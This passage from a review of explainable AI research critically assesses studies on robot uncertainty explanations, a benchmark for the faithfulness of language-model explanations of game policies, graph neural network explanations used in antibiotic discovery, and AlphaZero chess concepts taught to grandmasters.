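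The results supported none of the thesis's six hypotheses. The groups did not differ significantly on an immediate test or on another 24 to 36 hours later. Between the two tests, the control group got slightly worse and the other two groups improved. The abstract presents this as better retention, but only 30 people came back for the second test and the difference was not significant. Narayan estimates that a future study would need at least 20 people per group, and perhaps 40.

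In their written answers, most people reasoned about what the robot gained or lost by crossing certain squares. They tended to predict routes better than people who copied earlier examples or restated the task. But nobody assigned these styles at random, so people who were already better at the task may have been more likely to reason this way.

### Correcting a robot that says what it is unsure of

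An explanation can also help people fix a model. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) study a robot arm that learns to carry a cup from human demonstrations. If the cup stays upright in every demonstration but its distance from a laptop varies widely, the demonstrations don't show whether the person was indifferent to the laptop or just wasn't paying attention to it. Their program detects such variation, names the uncertain feature in a sentence, and requests new demonstrations.

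Twelve people taught a real robot arm under three conditions. The robot either gave no guidance, first showed them the route it would currently take, or named the feature it was uncertain about. The feature named was always the correct one, so the experiment tested how people used the explanation, not how well the program detects uncertainty. The researchers measured how much the new demonstrations changed the quality of the robot's preferred routes.

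| Condition | Change in quality |
|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 |
| Robot shows its route | −0.016 |
| Robot names the uncertain feature | +0.021 |

The explanation condition differed significantly from the other two in statistical tests, but the difference depends on how the robot learns. When the robot had named a feature, the learning program gave that feature more weight in the new demonstrations, on the assumption that people had attended to it. Without this weighting, the change after an explanation was −0.017, about the same as in the other conditions. When the researchers applied the weighting to all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant.

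So the sentence alone didn't improve the demonstrations in any way the unweighted program could use. Merker and colleagues argue that only the explanation justifies the weighting, because without it there is no way to tell what people were attending to. That seems reasonable, and it fits what people reported. Most of those given the explanation said they had concentrated on the named feature, whereas those who had watched the robot's route often misidentified the problem.

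Participants didn't find the task significantly less demanding with an explanation. Five preferred the explanation, five preferred seeing the robot's route, and two preferred no guidance.

### Replacing people with a language model

User studies are slow and expensive, so some researchers ask a language model to predict what a policy will do after reading an explanation. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, built CRAFTER-XAI-Bench for this purpose. It uses Crafter, an open-world game in which an agent gathers materials and makes tools. They trained three policies, rewarding one for seeking diamonds, one for hoarding items and one for not attacking monsters. They then wrote 41 scenarios, each with a policy, a game state and a question about the policy's behaviour.

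The test works as follows:

1. A method writes an explanation that answers the question.
2. A language model, the evaluator, reads the explanation and proposes five changes to the game state. For each one it predicts the policy's action from what the explanation claims.
3. A program makes each change and runs the policy.
4. The score is the share of predictions that match the policy's actual action.

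Suppose the explanation is that the agent is making a stone pickaxe to get iron. The evaluator might remove the iron and predict that the agent will do something else. If the agent still makes the pickaxe, the prediction counts as wrong, however convincing the explanation sounded.

Kim and colleagues also propose FAX, a method that runs similar checks before giving an explanation. It splits a draft into separate claims, tests the doubtful ones on the policy, and removes or rewrites those that fail.

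| How the explanation was made | Faithfulness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Raw output of explanation tools | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Language model without tools | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| Language model with tools, no checks | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| The same, with a general review of the draft | 0.18 | 0.96 |
| FAX | 0.46 | 0.97 |

A language model without access to the policy's workings wrote almost perfectly fluent explanations, but most of the predictions based on them were wrong. Asking the model to review its own draft hardly helped. This is strong evidence that neither fluency nor self-review makes an explanation faithful. The correct answers come from the policy itself, so the result doesn't depend on a language model's opinion of the explanation.

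The size of FAX's lead is harder to interpret. FAX and the benchmark both test claims by editing the game state, so FAX develops its explanations using almost the same kind of test that later scores them. The evaluator also writes different tests for each explanation, so an explanation that makes a few simple claims may get easier tests than one that describes a whole strategy. Kim and colleagues acknowledge the second problem. They also did not compare FAX with a method that could query the policy just as often without testing particular claims.

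An evaluator may also know the answer without the explanation. On three standard datasets, about diabetes, crime and loans, a language model without tools scored 0.74 (chance is 0.5), higher than FAX's 0.70. The researchers then retrained the classifiers without their most important feature, which the language model would predict to matter. The language model's score fell to 0.60 in the paper's table (0.68 in the text), while FAX's stayed about the same. Its original score apparently came partly from general knowledge of the three subjects.

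Researchers can use these tests to reject explanations that make false predictions, and can easily repeat them for thousands of cases. The tests can't show that a person would draw the same conclusions from an explanation, or would read it to the end. Kim and colleagues did no human study and say that one is needed to confirm that the gains improve human understanding.

### Very few studies test graph explanations on people

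There is much less evidence on whether explanations of graph neural networks help people understand the models. In the 2026 conference tutorial *GNN Explainers 2.0*, Khan, Ke and colleagues criticise existing methods for presenting numerical scores instead of structures that users know from their own field. They consider it an open question what makes an explanation acceptable to users and how explanations affect what users think and do.

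The few user studies tend to ask for opinions. *GraphXAIN* (2024), which turns graph explanations into written narratives, asked machine-learning researchers and practitioners how far they agreed with eight statements about, for example, how satisfying and convincing the explanation was. Given the Ms. Pac-Man results, such ratings are weak evidence of understanding. These participants also know far more about machine learning than most chemists or bank customers would.

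In *Deconfounding to Explanation Evaluation in Graph Neural Networks* (2022), participants saw a sentence from a film review drawn as a graph of words, and chose the best explanation of why the sentence was positive or negative. For "is more of an ordeal than an amusement", the instructions suggested an explanation that marks "ordeal". This measures plausibility, because participants judged what gave the sentence its tone. If a GNN had relied on "more than", they would probably have passed over the faithful explanation.

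*Multi-objective Explanations of GNN Predictions* (2021) comes closer to answering this question. It studies how people's acceptance of an explanation depends on whether it lets them reproduce the prediction and whether it identifies what would change the prediction. But people may accept an explanation without using it correctly. *Design Requirements for Human-Centered Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2024) sets out what users might need, such as a way to alter the input graph themselves, but doesn't test whether this helps them understand a model.

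None of these four works seems to have asked people to find a fault in a GNN or predict its output on a new graph. Predictions would be easy to score, because running the GNN would give the right answer. Researchers could show people explanations for several molecules, remove a bond from another molecule, and ask what the GNN will predict for it. Testing a second group without explanations would show how much people could work out from the molecules alone.

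## Where have these explanations been put to use?

The strongest practical case is a search for new antibiotics. Researchers extracted substructures from a GNN's predictions to help choose which compounds to test, and compounds from one resulting class treated infections in mice. In another study, top chess players matched more of the moves AlphaZero chose after researchers taught them concepts from AlphaZero's network, but it isn't clear that the concepts caused the improvement.

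The weakest evidence for an explanation is that experts find it sensible. An explanation has stronger support if it correctly predicts what the model will do in new cases. The strongest practical evidence is a result that people can confirm without the model, such as a compound that stops bacteria from growing. Even that doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation, because the compound can work when the explanation is wrong about why the network chose it.

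### A new class of antibiotics

Wong, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning*, looked for compounds that work against *Staphylococcus aureus*, including the methicillin-resistant strains known as MRSA. They worked as follows:

1. Test 39,312 compounds in the laboratory for activity against the bacterium and for toxicity to human cells.
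2. Train groups of GNNs on the results and use them to predict both properties for 12,076,365 other compounds.
3. For compounds with high predicted activity and low predicted toxicity, find the substructure behind the prediction of activity, which they call a rationale.
4. Use the rationales to sort the compounds into possible structural classes.
5. Test 283 compounds in the laboratory, or about one in 43,000 of those screened.

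The program uses Monte Carlo tree search, as SubgraphX does, to find a rationale, which is a small piece of the molecule that the network still predicts to be active. A rationale is therefore sufficient for the network's prediction, much like a subgraph with a low Fid−.

A rationale identifies a substructure that several promising compounds share. Scores alone do not show this, because two compounds that both score 0.8 may have nothing in common. Chemists can check whether known antibiotics already contain the substructure, look for other compounds that do, and vary the rest of the molecule. A class of related compounds is more useful than a single compound because most candidates fail, for example because they are toxic, and a related compound may not have the same fault.

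The laboratory tests supported this approach, since active compounds were more common in the classes based on rationales. One class worked against two kinds of hard-to-treat bacteria, MRSA and vancomycin-resistant enterococci, and reduced the number of bacteria in mice with MRSA infections of the skin or thigh.

The research team ran these tests itself, but the results are independent of the model, since bacteria grow or die regardless of what it predicts. The results confirm the predictions more directly than the explanations. The compounds would have worked equally well even if the GNN had responded to some other feature that usually accompanies the shared substructure. To measure what the rationales contributed, one could compare compounds with and without a rationale that had similar predicted scores. One could also compare the rationale-based classes with classes that a program forms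 by chemical similarity alone.

An explanation isn't necessary for finding a new antibiotic. A neural network had earlier led researchers to halicin, a compound unlike known antibiotics, without giving a reason for the prediction. The review *Artificial intelligence for antimicrobial resistance* puts halicin's Tanimoto similarity to known antibiotics at about 0.21. This measure divides the number of structural features two molecules share by the number found in either, so a value of 0.21 means that they share about a fifth of their combined features. The low value shows that halicin was structurally new. It isn't evidence that the discovery lacked a mechanistic explanation, although the review presents it that way.

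The rationale doesn't explain how the new compounds kill bacteria either. The networks learned only which compounds were active or toxic, so the mechanism had to come from further experiments. MIT News quotes Wong as saying that there is "pretty strong evidence" that the compounds disrupt the proton motive force. Bacteria need this gradient across their membrane to make ATP, the molecule that stores their energy. Halicin, which was found by the search without explanations, appears to work in a similar way, and its mechanism didn't come from the network either.

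The group has shared its findings with Phare Bio, a nonprofit co-founded by Wong's senior colleague James Collins, for further study of the compounds. Success in mice doesn't establish that a compound is safe and effective in patients, so these compounds are still far from being usable drugs.

### How researchers found new chess concepts

McGrath and colleagues had already shown that AlphaZero's network represents many concepts that chess players know. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that players might not know. Ordinary probes can't find such concepts because they need examples that a person has labelled.

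They started with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 Elo points apart, so the stronger one should score about 61% against the other. In such positions, the better move may depend on something the network learned late in training.

AlphaZero combines its network with a search through possible moves. For each position, the researchers compared the line of play that the search preferred with worse lines that it had also considered. They then looked for a list of weights $v$ that separates the two:

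$$\min_v \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \ \text{ for every step } t$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the network's activations at step $t$ of the better and the worse line, and $\|v\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. Making this sum small leaves most weights at zero. (Setting all of them to zero would satisfy the formula as it stands, so a working version needs some minimum gap between the two lines.)

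Suppose the gap must be at least 1, and the activations of the better line exceed those of the worse one by $(2, 0, 0.5)$ at the first step and $(1, -1, 0.5)$ at the second. The weights $(1, 0, 0)$ give gaps of 2 and 1. The weights $(0, 0, 2)$ also work, with a gap of 1 at each step, but their sum is twice as large, so the program selects the first list. If the better line is good because it avoids something, the researchers reverse the inequality.

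A list of weights found in this way may describe a familiar idea, or fit only one position. Schut and colleagues therefore applied two filters. The first tests whether a concept can be taught. They collected other positions that satisfy the same inequalities, called prototypes, and trained a student on AlphaZero's move probabilities in them. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. They then tested the student on prototypes it hadn't trained on.

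In the examples shown, students learned a concept much faster from its prototypes than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, a student reached a level that had taken AlphaZero 10,000 to 250,000 training steps of self-play. However, training on prototypes improved the student's play even in random positions more than training on random positions did. This suggests the prototypes were good teaching material in general, so a student's progress isn't proof that it learned one particular concept.

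The second filter tests whether a concept is new. The researchers ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network. In one late layer, the activations varied in 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the grandmasters' games. They kept a concept only if, for every number of directions they tried, they could reconstruct its weights more accurately from the main directions in AlphaZero's games than from the same number in the grandmasters' games.

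The teachability step removed 97.6% of the concepts, and the novelty filter removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving about 17 in every 1,000. The novelty filter is a rough measure, because an idea that strong players understand well may still be rare in recorded games if the right positions seldom arise.

### What the grandmasters learned

Four grandmasters who hold or have held world championship titles took part. Each player solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

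| Player | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

(The paper gives player 4's gain as 6%, apparently because it divides both scores by 16.)

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moves it two squares further, where Black can chase it away with a pawn, and then retreats it to the square the grandmaster chose. The detour takes an extra move, but the pawn's advance weakens the protection of Black's king. White can later give up the queen, which players value at 9 points, for a knight and a bishop worth 6 together, and still have the better position. Without the pawn's move, the same sacrifice loses. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles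 for this concept before the lesson and two of the four afterwards.

Scores improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. Schut and colleagues report a statistically significant average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because eight gains and two losses with a net gain of 11 puzzles give at least 0.32 by the usual formula. Under a sign test, which ignores the size of the changes, a split at least as uneven as 8 to 2 would arise by chance about 11% of the time. The improvement is probably real, but the evidence for it is weaker than reported.

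All four players studied AlphaZero's solutions, and the study describes no control group. The players may therefore have improved simply because they had learned to expect strange moves, as a strong player will after a dozen puzzles in which the natural move is wrong. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely with players who look for unusual ideas all the time. The second set of puzzles may also have been easier, although the researchers assigned puzzles to the two sets at random.

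The missing comparison matters especially because the players saw positions and AlphaZero's moves, but no description of any concept or label showing which puzzles belonged together. Anyone can get a strong move and its continuation from an ordinary chess engine, so the explanation added only the choice of puzzles. To find out whether this choice helped, the researchers would need a second group of players who studied AlphaZero's solutions to equally difficult positions with no concept in common. They made a similar comparison for the student networks, but it used random positions, which may have been less instructive for other reasons.

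The players' comments are very weak evidence. They called the ideas "clever" and "very interesting", and some moves "not natural". The researchers found it hard to say what the puzzles for one concept had in common. They describe the concept in the bishop puzzle as a way of exploiting the opponent's weaknesses while improving one's own pieces, which could describe many good moves.

There is some evidence that such lists of weights influence the network's choices. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, the preprint of the same study, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tested whether strengthening a concept inside AlphaZero changes its moves. But they used concepts that people already knew, so the test isn't direct evidence that the new ones influence its moves.

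The players' scores did not independently confirm the concepts, because AlphaZero supplied the correct answers. AlphaZero plays much better than any person, so agreeing with it is usually a good sign. But a stronger test would be whether players who learned a concept got better results in real games from positions where it applies.

### Network operators, and policies that are graph networks

Researchers also want to use these explanations to help run mobile networks. An operator can divide one physical network into "slices", for example one for emergency services and another for video, and a policy can decide how much capacity each gets. *Towards transparent 6G AI-RAN* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) surveys explanation methods for such policies and names trust and accountability as obstacles to using the policies. It divides the methods into post-hoc explanations, symbolic versions of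 the policy, and methods that let a person steer it. It also describes testbeds for testing the methods in realistic network conditions.

Researchers can use a testbed to check whether an explanation predicts what the policy will do when traffic changes. To test separately whether explanations help operators, they could give two groups of operators the same proposed allocations, include explanations for only one group, and count how many harmful allocations each group rejects. They would use the traffic that follows to determine which allocations were harmful, so the result wouldn't depend on the policy's own estimates.

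Different people would need different explanations. Arana-Catania, Sonee and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable reinforcement and causal learning for improving trust to 6G stakeholders*, criticise most research for ignoring this, and distinguish between service providers, legal authorities and end users. An engineer may want to know whether the policy will leave a network slice short of resources again, while a regulator may ask whether it treats some customers worse than others.

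They recommend reward machines, which split a task into stages and specify which events lead from one stage to the next. For a network, the stages might be "restore the emergency slice" and then "share out the remaining capacity". This gives an operator a long-term reason for an action that looks wasteful at the time. But because a reward machine describes the task, its explanation is wrong if the policy has learned a different goal. A causal graph of a game has the same limitation.

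Neither the antibiotic study nor the chess study explains a policy that is a GNN. The antibiotic model is a GNN that doesn't choose actions, and AlphaZero's policy isn't a GNN. A GNN policy would suit a power grid, whose substations and lines form a graph. Explaining it would require identifying both the part of the grid a decision depends on and the later outcome the decision is meant to bring about.

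If such a policy switches off a line, an explanatory subgraph might mark two nearby lines but wouldn't show whether the action relieves an overload now or prevents one in an hour. A forecast of each kind of reward could show that switching off the line is expected to avoid an overload penalty three steps later. A researcher could then take the gradient of that one forecast with respect to each edge, as Towers and colleagues did with pixels, to see which lines the expected penalty depends on.

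Testing this explanation would again raise the problem of what it means to remove an edge, because a line can be removed from either the policy's input or the simulated grid. If a researcher deletes the line only from the input, the policy acts on a false map of the grid. The result shows what the policy uses, but the input may be physically impossible, with power flowing to a substation that no line reaches. If the researcher disconnects the line in a simulator instead, the input stays realistic, but power shifts to other lines and changes their readings. The policy may then act differently because of those readings, even if it never used the disconnected line.
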